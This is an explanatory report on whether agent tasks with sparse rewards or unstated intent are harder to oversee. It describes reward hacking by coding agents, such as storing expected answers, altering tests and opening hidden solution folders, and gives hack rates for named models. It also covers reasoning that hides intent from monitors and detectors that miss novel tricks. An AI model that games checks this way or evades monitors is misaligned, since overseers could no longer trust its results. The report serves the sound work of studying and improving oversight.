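# Are agent tasks with sparse rewards or unstated goals harder to oversee?

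## What reward sparsity is and why it might affect oversight

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, and uses the results to choose its next action. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, and the training process gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusts the agent's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A reward is sparse when it arrives rarely, often once at the end of a task, and is zero for most attempts. Researchers have long studied sparse rewards because they make learning slow. Recent surveys disagree about whether they also make an agent harder to supervise.

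### Training an agent by reward

Suppose that an online shop charges the wrong postage on some orders, and its developers ask an agent to repair the function that computes the price. They have ten tests, each of which feeds the function an order and compares the result with the right price. At every point the agent faces a state (the code as it stands and the messages so far) and picks an action, such as editing a line or running a test. The rule by which it picks is its policy, and the full record of one attempt is a trajectory. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of the rewards that follow:

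G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual setup for language models, in which γ is 1, every intermediate reward is zero, and one reward comes at the end.

Something has to supply that final reward. A verifier is the test, program, model or person that decides whether work counts as successful, and in the shop's case it is the set of ten tests. The developers could use it in two ways. They could pay a reward of 1 when all ten tests pass and 0 otherwise, which is sparse. Or they could pay a tenth for every test that passes. That is a dense reward, one that comes for steps or for partial progress, so that most attempts receive some graded feedback. A common family of training methods runs several attempts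 at the same task and reinforces each one according to how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. Four attempts might come out like this:

| Attempt | Tests passed | Sparse reward | Against average | Dense reward | Against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.3 | −0.35 |
| B | 5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| C | 8 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.8 | +0.15 |
| D | 10 | 1 | +0.75 | 1.0 | +0.35 |

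Under the sparse reward, attempt C, which nearly finished the job, is discouraged as much as attempt A. If D had failed a single test, all four sparse rewards would have been zero and the agent would have learned nothing from the group. *T1* (2026), a paper on agents that work through a computer's command line, reports this problem in real training. Many tasks were too hard for the model to finish, so partly successful attempts all scored zero, and the researchers switched to rewarding the agent for each check it satisfied. They could do this only because they had already built many checks into their tasks, and another set of tasks had too few.

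Games show the same contrast. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, writes that the system that mastered Go received zero reward until the game ended, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. For the video game Dota, OpenAI's engineers combined many signals into a weighted sum. When they tried rewarding only wins and losses, training was an order of magnitude slower.

### Intent, proxy and oversight

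The shop wants correct postage on every order, including kinds of order that nobody thought to test, in code that its developers can maintain. That is the intent: what the person who set the task wants, including what that person did not say. The ten tests are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intent. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the distance between the two as

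Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

where x is the task, y is the agent's output, r\* is the worth of that output by the intent and r̃ is its reward by the proxy.

Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats the intent. For example, an agent could write a function that recognises the ten test orders and returns the ten expected prices. It would earn a proxy reward of 1, but the function would be almost useless to the shop. Wang and colleagues list this among the known exploits used by coding agents, along with rewriting the tests so that they always pass.

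Oversight means checking whether an agent's work and conduct match the intent, and correcting them when they do not. A supervisor can use much more than the reward to do this. Whether the training reward was sparse or dense, the supervisor can read the code, review the trajectory, or test the function on orders the agent never saw.

### The learner's problem and the supervisor's problem

When reward is sparse, the learner has to work out which of many steps earned it, a problem called credit assignment. If the only reward comes at the end and the discount factor γ is 1, the return is the same from every step, so a useful edit and a pointless one get equal credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that agent trajectories run to between 10 and 100 or more turns and often to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). One wrong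 command at turn 3 can then cause dozens of correct later actions to receive the same penalty. Zhang also proves that a trajectory's text and outcome may not be enough to tell whether a step helped or hurt, because two worlds in which the step has opposite causal effects can produce identical records.

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separate two kinds of reward sparsity that earlier theory usually treated together. Spatial sparsity means that few behaviours earn any reward, and temporal sparsity means that the reward comes only after a long sequence of actions. They solved a small mathematical model in which an agent learns to pursue a target and earns a high reward only by ending up close to it. Learning time grew exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, which make it harder to reach the target by chance, but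 did not grow with the number of time steps. The model is linear and gives each time step its own parameters, so it helps explain the mechanism but does not predict how language models will learn. For language models, longer tasks also make reward rarer. For example, if a task has forty steps that must all be right, and the agent gets each right 95% of the time, only about 13% of attempts succeed.

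Counting rewards also does not measure how hard a task is to learn. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) define reward density in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* as the share of all possible transitions between states that carry a reward above the base level, and they call a task sparse when that share is far below 1. In their example, 3 of 101 transitions carried such a reward. Closing off up to four unrewarded transitions raised the density slightly, but an agent exploring at random reached the exit less often. In another test, they held density constant and varied the delay between completing a subtask and receiving its reward. Agents learned better policies when the delay was short.

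The supervisor instead has to find out whether the reward was deserved. Suppose attempt D in the table passed its ten tests by storing the ten answers. Both ways of scoring would still rank it first. The sparse reward would reinforce it more strongly (0.75 against 0.35), but the mistake is the same under both, and to correct it someone has to look at the code or try an eleventh order. Mathewson similarly distinguishes the "RL Problem" of optimising a given reward efficiently from the "Reward Problem" of obtaining a reward that fits human purposes.

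A task with sparse rewards can still have results that are easy to check. A formal proof may earn a single reward after thousands of failed attempts, but a proof checker can settle whether it is valid. Frequent rewards can also lead an agent away from the goal. In a boat-racing game that Yang and colleagues describe, the agent earned rewards for collecting items as well as for winning, and it learned to circle a small area collecting the same items over and over without finishing the race.

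Sparsity plainly worsens credit assignment. What it does to the supervisor's problem is in dispute.

### Two opposed positions

Wang and colleagues argue that sparse supervision encourages reward hacking. In long tasks, they say, rewarding only the final state "leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained", and agents find degenerate shortcuts. They reason that a verifier compresses a rich piece of work into one number, so many different behaviours receive the same number. For example, a valid argument and a fabricated one may both end in the right answer. Training then favours whichever behaviour is easiest to produce. An agent told to answer a question by searching the web might run the search, ignore the results and guess from what it already knows, and it would still earn full reward if the guess were right.

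Vastola and Rajan's model shows a simple version of this effect. Its target reward depends only on where the agent ends up, so the agent first learns to get there by a crooked path. A separate penalty on effort, applied at every step, later straightens the path. Without that penalty, any route to the same endpoint would score equally well.

On this view, the remedy is to reward the steps too. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), which compares sparse and dense rewards in a coding environment, describes the belief that dense rewards reduce hacking as typical. The argument is strongest when a sound process is part of what the user wants. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) assumes that it is, and treats a reward for the final answer alone as underspecified because the true reward would also check that the reasoning was complete and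 sound. That seems right for a medical diagnosis, since a lucky guess is no evidence that the next patient will be diagnosed correctly. But if the finished product can be checked completely, a poor process may not harm the user.

Yang and colleagues take the opposite view. They write that sparse rewards are harder to hack because "they offer fewer degrees of freedom", and that each term a designer adds to guide the agent gives it something new to exploit. Each added term is a proxy with its own errors. The boat is one example, and Mathewson reports another from Sony's racing agent, which was rewarded for progress around the track. When its opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow behind and collect that reward without risking a collision, so the engineers had to add a reward for overtaking.

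Step-by-step grading of reasoning has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues, who traced much of the hacking of step graders to adding up the scores of successive steps. They largely fixed the problem by using the lowest score among the later steps as the value instead of the sum, so that an agent could not make up for a bad step by adding steps that score well. A sparse reward also leaves the agent free to choose its method. Yang and colleagues credit this freedom for "Move 37", a famous and unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo, which a grader trained on ordinary human play might well have marked down.

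In their survey, Yang and colleagues concede that coarse rewards can produce models that are right for the wrong reasons, which they count as a drawback for safety. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge problems in theirs. They report that graders of reasoning steps give higher scores to longer steps even when the logic is unchanged, and that agents can learn to write convincing steps that have no connection to the final answer.

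Wang and colleagues focus on behaviours that a single score fails to tell apart. Step rewards reduce the number of these behaviours if the step checks are accurate. But step rewards also add places where a score can be wrong, which is the problem Yang and colleagues focus on. Which effect is larger depends on how good the checks are, and good checks are scarce. Of 42 credit-assignment methods that Zhang examined in full text, 32 had to deal with intermediate steps whose correctness was unavailable or known only through a proxy.

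How the designer adds the extra reward also matters. Molinghen and Lenaerts describe potential-based reward shaping, a technique from 1999 that assigns each state a potential and rewards the agent for the change in potential as it moves. The agent loses its bonus for moving forward if it moves back, so it gains nothing by going in circles, and the policy that was best under the original reward remains best. This kind of dense reward adds no new incentive to cheat, but it does not fix flaws in the original reward, and choosing the potentials takes knowledge of the task that designers often lack.

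Reward sparsity may also affect the evidence left for a supervisor. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised bad intentions in a model's written reasoning during training. Light pressure could help, but under strong pressure the model learned to hide its intentions behind harmless-looking text. Rewarding intermediate steps can therefore make the reasoning less reliable as a record for the supervisor, while rewarding only the outcome puts less direct pressure on it. Whether that advantage outweighs the greater freedom to take shortcuts has to be tested empirically.

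### Loose uses of "sparse reward"

Specialists don't use the term "sparse reward" consistently. Molinghen and Lenaerts found that only a handful of the studies that blame sparsity for a task's difficulty define it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says the literature often confuses sparse rewards with delayed ones. *VAPO* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, distinguishes rewards by how finely they are graded, calling a verifier's 0 or 1 sparse and a learned score between −4 and 4 dense. When a learned model gives one score to a whole response, Zhang calls the signal dense, while Yang and colleagues class it as typically sparse.

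In discussions of agents, people also use "sparse reward" for tasks that are only vague, long or self-directed, though such tasks can have frequent rewards. A request for "a good report on the housing market" would still be vague if a grader scored every paragraph. Moving a company's software to a new system may take days, but tests can confirm each stage. An agent rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations has no assigned goal, yet it may receive reward at almost every step. Each of these properties can make oversight harder in a different way, and evidence about one may not hold for the others, so each kind of task needs separate treatment.

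## Describing a task and measuring how hard it is to oversee

A supervisor may have to choose between writing more tests, reading the agent's code and paying an expert to judge the result. The best choice depends on the task, so the supervisor should start by describing it. Five properties matter most:

- How often feedback arrives. It may come after almost every step, or only once at the end.
- How reliably the verifier tells success from failure. A program that compares two prices gives the same answer every time. Two designers may disagree about whether a web page looks professional.
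- How much of the intent the check covers. The online shop's ten tests, for instance, reveal nothing about whether its developers can maintain the code.
- How long the work is. Researchers measure this length, also called the horizon, in steps, hours or amount of output.
- Who sets the goal. Usually a person does, but some agents generate their own goals or pick a question within a broad topic.

Reliability and coverage are easy to confuse. The ten tests check ten orders very reliably but miss most of what the shop wants. An experienced developer could consider everything the shop wants and still reach a different verdict from another developer.

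Here is how five common tasks compare:

| Task | Feedback | Reliability of the check | Intent covered | Length | Who sets the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Rare, often one verdict on the whole proof | Very high | Nearly all, if the theorem is stated correctly | Minutes to weeks | User |
| Bug fix with tests | Once at the end, or per test | High for the tested behaviour | Part | Minutes to hours | User |
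| Website from a one-line request | Rare, unless the user comments on drafts | Moderate, since graders differ on taste | Little, since most wishes are unsaid | Minutes to hours | User, who leaves most details to the agent |
| Exploration driven by curiosity | At almost every step | High for novelty, undefined for usefulness | None, since nobody assigned a task | No fixed end | Agent, within a formula its designers chose |
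| Research paper | Rare, sometimes only after peer review | Low, since experts disagree | Part, since reviewers seldom repeat the work | Days to months | User picks the topic, agent often picks the question |

These are typical cases. A bug fix with three careless tests would rate much lower than one with fifty good ones. Still, the proof and the research paper are at opposite extremes of reliability, though feedback is rare for both.

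The description helps the supervisor decide where to focus. If the check is reliable but narrow, adding tests or reading the code makes sense. If it is broad but unreliable, more graders or clearer criteria should help more. For long tasks, the supervisor needs a way to inspect the trajectory without reading all of it. When the agent picks the goal, someone has to decide whether that goal is acceptable before judging how well the agent achieved it.

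### Three qualities of a verifier

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, judges verifiers by three qualities. Scalability means the verifier uses few enough resources to run as often as training requires. Faithfulness is how much of the user's true intent its verdicts reflect. Robustness means its verdicts stay accurate on varied and adversarial inputs, including outputs from a model being trained to score well.

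The team argues that most existing verifiers achieve only two of three properties: scalability, faithfulness to intent, and robustness. Unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour, are scalable and relatively robust but capture little of the intent. A language model judge is scalable and can consider the whole request, but a model in training can learn to exploit it. Expert review is faithful and robust, but experts don't have enough time to grade millions of attempts.

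This is a useful rule of thumb, though the team supports it more with argument than with measurement. The team cites Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no single procedure can correctly decide an interesting property of behaviour for every possible program. But a supervisor only has to check the program the agent wrote, and can require it to be in a form that is easy to check. Proof checking also seems to have all three qualities, as long as the user wants exactly the stated theorem and the agent can't tamper with the checker. The qualities also come in degrees. Test suites count as relatively robust, yet the same team caught coding agents looking up the published fix for a bug or altering the tests.

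Faithfulness is particularly hard to assess. The Qwen team built an agent to judge, before training, whether each coding task's instructions were clear and whether its tests matched them. The team then compared the agent's answers with human labels, using a score that combines false alarms and misses, where 100 is perfect. The best score was about 95 for clarity but only 81 for the match between tests and instructions, and the agent needed to see the correct solution to reach 81. So a supervisor who fills in the "intent covered" column will often be guessing.

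### What the usual measures miss

Oversight difficulty is the amount of resources a supervisor needs to reach a given error rate in judging an agent's work, or the error rate with a given amount of resources. Studies usually report narrower measures.

One common measure is the gap between visible and held-out scores. Held-out tests cover the same requirements as the visible tests, but the agent never sees them. If the shop's agent passes all ten visible tests but only six of ten held-out ones, the gap is 40 percentage points. A large gap shows that the visible score is too high, but it doesn't identify the cause.

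Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, scripts three runs of a task in which an agent has to match six orders with their delivery records. The visible score is the share of orders on the agent's list that it has marked complete. In the first run, the agent honestly works through all six orders, gets three wrong and marks all six complete. In the second, it does only three but marks all six complete. In the third, it does three and deletes the others from the list. Every run has a visible score of 1.0 and a true score of 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. To distinguish cheating from honest failure, Kezendirane replays each run, undoes the suspected manipulation and recomputes the visible score. It drops to 0.5 for the two cheating runs and stays at 1.0 for the honest one. Few benchmarks make this distinction. SpecBench, which uses long coding projects, counts the whole gap as hacking.

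A second measure is the rate of confirmed hacks, which are hacks that a person or a dependable rule has verified. It misses hacks that nobody found. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, searched for hacks in two ways for *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Its staff inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, and they had a language model read the transcripts. On one set of runs, both methods found the same two hacks, only the language model found another two, and only the score inspection found one more. METR concluded that its counts might be significant underestimates.

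An evaluation's result can depend heavily on how evaluators score the cheating they detect. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a person would need for tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if detected cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

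A high hack rate also doesn't mean an agent is hard to oversee. An agent that cheats in a third of its runs and describes the cheating in its final report may be easier to supervise than one that cheats in 1% and hides it.

The usual measure for work that no program can check is how much graders agree with each other. This agreement depends heavily on what the graders have to decide. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, people applied fixed pass-or-fail criteria and agreed 99.8% of the time. An automated grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had people write their own rubrics, or lists of grading criteria. The rubrics averaged about 11 criteria, and two people's rubrics for the same case differed in length by 3.6 criteria. Fewer than half of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other,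 and on one case the scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

Even within one project, how often evaluators agree varies with the question they are asked. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests AI on freelance jobs. Its evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on its main measure, the automation rate. When they compared two AI deliverables and could also call a tie, they agreed only 56.9% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

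High agreement between graders can be misleading. They may share a blind spot and all miss the same error. They will also often agree by chance when nearly all the work fails. Two graders who each reject 95% of deliverables at random would agree about 90% of the time. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for chance agreement, but *GDPval* (2025), another benchmark of professional work, found them less suited to its scale of win, tie and loss.

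Expert hours per verdict are the most direct measure of the effort oversight takes. The *Remote Labor Index* allowed evaluators at most 20 minutes for a verdict on the automation rate and 30 minutes for a comparison. These limits show how much time the researchers were willing to spend, but a correct verdict may take longer. The researchers expect agreement among evaluators to fall as AI deliverables become more complex, and suggest longer evaluations as one remedy.

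Reviewers can also get faster without becoming more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants looked for errors in an agent's work using an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Oversight would have looked easier if only time had been measured, so studies need to report error rates alongside the time spent.

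### Detectors and base rates

Supervisors with thousands of runs can't read them all, so they often use a detector, usually another language model, to flag suspicious ones. A detector can miss a hack or raise a false alarm about a run without one. Setting the detector to flag more runs usually reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Kezendirane measured this trade-off on 60 runs of the delivery task, of which 14 contained an attempt to cheat and 35 were honest failures. With one prompt, a small model caught 13 of the attempts but flagged 20 of the honest failures. With a second prompt, it flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 attempts. Given the same inputs as the small model had with the second prompt, Google's more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 attempts and flagged one honest failure. Two simple rules written for the two known tricks caught all 14 attempts, also with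 one false alarm.

Those numbers apply only to familiar hacks. Kezendirane also scripted runs in which the agent added easy, irrelevant orders to its list to raise the share it completed. Neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned this trick. Gemini flagged none of the 25 runs, although its explanations usually mentioned the extra orders. The small model flagged all 25, but when it saw the plain log of actions, all its explanations incorrectly described the agent as removing required orders.

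A detector's accuracy also depends on the evidence it has. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, found that a detector reading only the transcript was far less accurate than one with records from the system that ran and scored the agent. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that when the user in a transcript had accepted a hacked solution, detectors often treated that as proof that the work was honest.

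Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if hacks are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 runs are hacks, and that a detector catches 80% of hacks and flags 5% of honest runs. It catches 16 hacks. It also flags 49 of the 980 honest runs, so only 16 of its 65 flags are right, or about a quarter. If h is the share of runs that are hacks, s the share of hacks caught and f the share of honest runs flagged, then

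share of flags that are right = hs / (hs + (1 − h)f)

The same detector looks much better where hacks are common:

| Hacks in 1,000 runs | Caught | Missed | Honest runs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 40 | 80% |

The detector is equally good in both rows, but the agent cheated more often on the second task. Because of this, a supervisor who looked only at the last column might wrongly conclude that the second task was easier to oversee.

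Real evaluations come close to the first row. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) cites METR's tests of GPT-5, which found 18 hacks in 789 runs. The detector had a false-alarm rate of 4.6% and missed 16.7% of hacks. If those rates held across all the runs, it would have caught 15 hacks and flagged about 35 runs without hacks, so around 30% of its flags would have been correct.

In November 2025, METR ran a detector on 385 runs of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The detector flagged 27 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them as hacks. This left far fewer runs for people to read, but METR had to rely on the detector for the other 358. Its evidence that the detector was reliable was that it had caught 95% of known hacks by other models.

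### Comparing detection methods in EvilGenie

Gabor and colleagues built EvilGenie to compare ways of detecting hacks on the same tasks. For each of 154 hard programming-contest problems, they gave agents a folder containing the problem, a file for the solution, a set of tests and the script that runs them. The agents could read and edit everything in the folder, so they could easily store the expected answers or change the tests. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten tests, without telling the agents.

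Nine of the problems had unfair tests, which either accepted only one of many valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The researchers analysed these problems separately because an agent could hardly pass them without cheating. Outright hacking was rare on the other 145 problems. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each hacked 0.7% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Code hacked 2.1%. Claude Code also submitted heuristic solutions to 20.7% of them. Such a solution might solve small cases properly and print 0 for all large ones. The researchers classed heuristic solutions as undesirable but not as hacks.

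Held-out tests were an imperfect way to catch hacks and heuristics. Across all 154 problems, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Human reviewers found that seven were hacks, three were heuristics and four were honest attempts that were too slow or had missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones, because the problem's tests were poorly chosen. Some hacks failed even the visible tests, so a supervisor who examined only successful runs would have missed them.

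A language model that read the problem and the final code did better. Among 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which were hacks, GPT-5 missed two hacks and raised three false alarms. Both misses and two of the false alarms came from the unfair problems. The older GPT-3.5 missed half the hacks.

Watching for edits to the test files was the least informative method. It found one case in which Gemini changed the test script, which the researchers counted as a hack even though Gemini's solution was correct, and five in which Gemini deleted the script after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up. This method can't catch an agent that stores the expected answers in its own code, because that agent never touches the test files.

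With only 12 hacks, EvilGenie can't rank the better judges against each other. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues expect hacks to be harder to spot in large codebases. More fundamentally, people reviewed the submissions that some method had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that fooled every method would probably have counted as honest work.

### Planting hacks that a program can detect

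Researchers can avoid that problem by deliberately building opportunities to cheat into the task. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) wrap an existing task in a program that handles every action the agent takes. They define each hack as a function that returns 1 if an action in a given situation counts as that hack and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to interpret the transcript. In a word-guessing game, for instance, they hide the answer in a file and record a hack if the agent opens it.

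Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 command-line tasks. They added a folder named "admin" containing each task's reference solution and tests, and software recorded every access to those files. Five models attempted every task under five sets of instructions, for a total of 2,225 runs. Of the 2,183 runs that finished, 16.4% contained a hack.

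The hack rate depended heavily on the instructions. With no warning, it ranged from 22.7% for Kimi K3 to 47.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions lowered it to between 11.8% and 25.0% for four of the models, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. When the instructions explicitly forbade reading the folder, three models never read it, but GLM-5.2 still hacked in 4.5% of runs and Gemini in 16.3%.

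These rates are a lower bound because the software can detect only hacks that the researchers planted. It is also less clear what a flag means when the agent received no warning. A note in the folder describes its contents as solutions and tests used to validate the tasks, but doesn't forbid opening them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user and offered to redo the work without them. The software correctly recorded the access, but whether this was cheating is debatable. Runs with an explicit ban give clearer evidence of misconduct.

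The main advantage for studying oversight is that researchers know which runs contain a planted hack before any detector or human reviewer looks at them, so they can count misses directly.

### Designing a fair comparison

Comparing a benchmark that has sparse rewards with one that doesn't can mislead us about whether sparse rewards make oversight harder, because the benchmarks may differ in other ways too. METR's results for OpenAI's o3 are an example. The model hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, many of which are scored simply as pass or fail. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where agents try to push a score as high as possible. Graded scoring may not be the reason, because on RE-Bench the model could also read the entire scoring function, the tasks may have been harder, and the software connecting the model to them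 was different. METR mentions all three as possible explanations, and the data can't separate them.

The same models can hack at very different rates on different benchmarks. Roth and colleagues found that four of their models hacked at most 2% of the time on EvilGenie but 78–100% of the time on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions so that only a cheating agent can pass. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the terminal tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, graders judged 57.1% of runs by seven agents to be hacks. These figures mostly reflect which shortcuts each benchmark offers and what it counts as a hack.

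Difficulty is another confounder. In the hack-verifiable games, the researchers made tasks harder by allowing fewer guesses in the word game or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. For most models and games, the hack rate rose with each step in difficulty. Models also succeed less often on harder tasks, which makes rewards sparser, so sparsity and hacking can rise together without one causing the other. Poorly made tasks have a similar effect. The Qwen team found that unclear instructions or mismatched tests were much more common among the tasks its model never solved.

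Using benchmark scores to study training rewards has another problem. METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score on an evaluation. Its habits come from earlier training, which may have used quite different rewards. To learn how sparse rewards affect an agent, researchers have to train copies of the same starting model, some with sparse rewards and others with dense ones.

A fair comparison therefore keeps the task and the model the same and changes one property at a time. To study reward frequency, the shop's developers could train one copy of the agent with the sparse reward and another with the dense one. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* makes this kind of comparison and evaluates both versions by the number of fully correct answers. To study unstated intent, researchers could delete a requirement from the instructions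 and keep the same checks. To study reliability, they could make the verifier return the wrong verdict in a known share of cases.

Kezendirane changed both the agent and the task between the first study and a later one, and could not tell which change was responsible for the drop in cheating attempts. In the first study, 14 of 60 runs contained an attempt to cheat, compared with 4 of 288 submitted runs in the later one. The later study also had too few cases to test the detectors properly, since its main comparison was between those 4 attempts and a single honest failure with an inflated score.

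The true label of each run must stay hidden from both the agent and the supervisor. If the agent can see the private check, it may learn to satisfy that check too, and the check would no longer measure success independently. If the supervisor can see the labels, its accuracy doesn't measure how hard the runs are to judge. In Kezendirane's setup, a private program checks whether the agent really did the task, a separate replay checks whether it cheated, and the detectors don't see either result.

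Supervisors in each condition also need the same evidence and the same budget of time or money. Researchers should report the hack rate separately from the share of hacks that supervisors miss and the share of honest runs that they flag. Suppose training with sparse rewards doubled the number of hacks but left each one just as easy to spot. The agent would behave worse, and a larger share of the supervisors' flags would be correct, but any single run would be just as hard to judge as before.

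## Supervising tasks with a clear test of success

For some tasks, a fixed rule decides whether the work is done. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, a hidden test suite passes or fails a bug fix, and a hacking exercise ends when the agent submits the right secret string. The supervisor sets up the rule once, and a computer can then apply it to every attempt. This works very well for formal proofs but less well for software, because agents often find ways to satisfy the rule without doing the work.

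### Machine-checked proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are too many steps for a person. In Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, the user writes a statement that defines the theorem and a proof that justifies it. A program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones. A proof that passes is valid however it was found, even if an agent copied it or stumbled on it after a million failures.

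In theorem proving, success is about as sparse as it can be. An agent can check smaller results along the way, but the theorem remains unproved until the agent closes the last gap in the proof.

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. But the Lean and Mathlib communities, the volunteers and developers who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

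The computing itself took far less than a day. Sutherland (2026) logged each check in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. One independent checker, nanoda, checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Anyone with about 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space can repeat the main checks.

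The communities used several checkers because any one of them could have a bug. Lean's official kernel has had a bug that affected its reliability, and its developers fixed it within four hours of its discovery, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet. Different people wrote the other checkers in different programming languages. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The checks also ran on an inert data file exported from the proof, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered with them.

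### What a person still has to check

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes its statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the intended theorem. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, discusses how this can go wrong.

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a formal version that looks right but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. This version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would eventually be noticed. A mistake that made the statement weaker would be more dangerous, because the agent could then prove it and appear to have finished the job.

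The code may also prove something other than the result a paper announces. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a solution to a problem open since 1960, but its code covered only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code proved the main theorems, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

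Some statements take much more work to check than others. The Riemann hypothesis was already defined in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. In ordinary notation, the definition says:

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½

Here s is a complex number and ζ is the Riemann zeta function, which Mathlib also defines. By contrast, when the company Axiom produced a machine-checked classification of finite simple groups, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of new definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Buzzard writes that the best evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's code had proved the theorem, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

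A person also has to check the axioms, the assumptions that a proof can use without justifying them. Someone could hide an extra axiom among millions of lines to make a false theorem provable, or change a definition to alter what the statement means. Software can look for both. Sutherland's log shows that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib is identical to the official one. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved exactly matched Mathlib's statement.

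So the supervisor had to understand a short statement, the definitions behind it and three axioms, but none of the 17 million lines of argument. This is strong evidence that sparse rewards and enormous output do not by themselves make work hard to oversee, at least when the user wants to know whether a theorem is true. Understanding why it is true still takes a lot more work, and the Lean communities look forward to mathematicians explaining the proof's ideas.

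Independent checking can also depend on help from the developer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. Publishing an exported proof that other people can check on their own machines avoids this dependence.

### When passing the test is not enough

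Software tests rarely cover everything the user wants, and agents can sometimes interfere with them. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team turns real bug fixes from the code-sharing site GitHub into tasks with tests. An automated pipeline separates each fix from the tests that came with it, then restores the software to its state before the fix. An agent gets this broken version and a description of the problem, and its reward depends on whether its repair passes the tests. The tests must fail on the broken version and pass on the version with the original fix. This requirement shows that the tests can distinguish one good repair from no repair, but they may still accept a bad repair.

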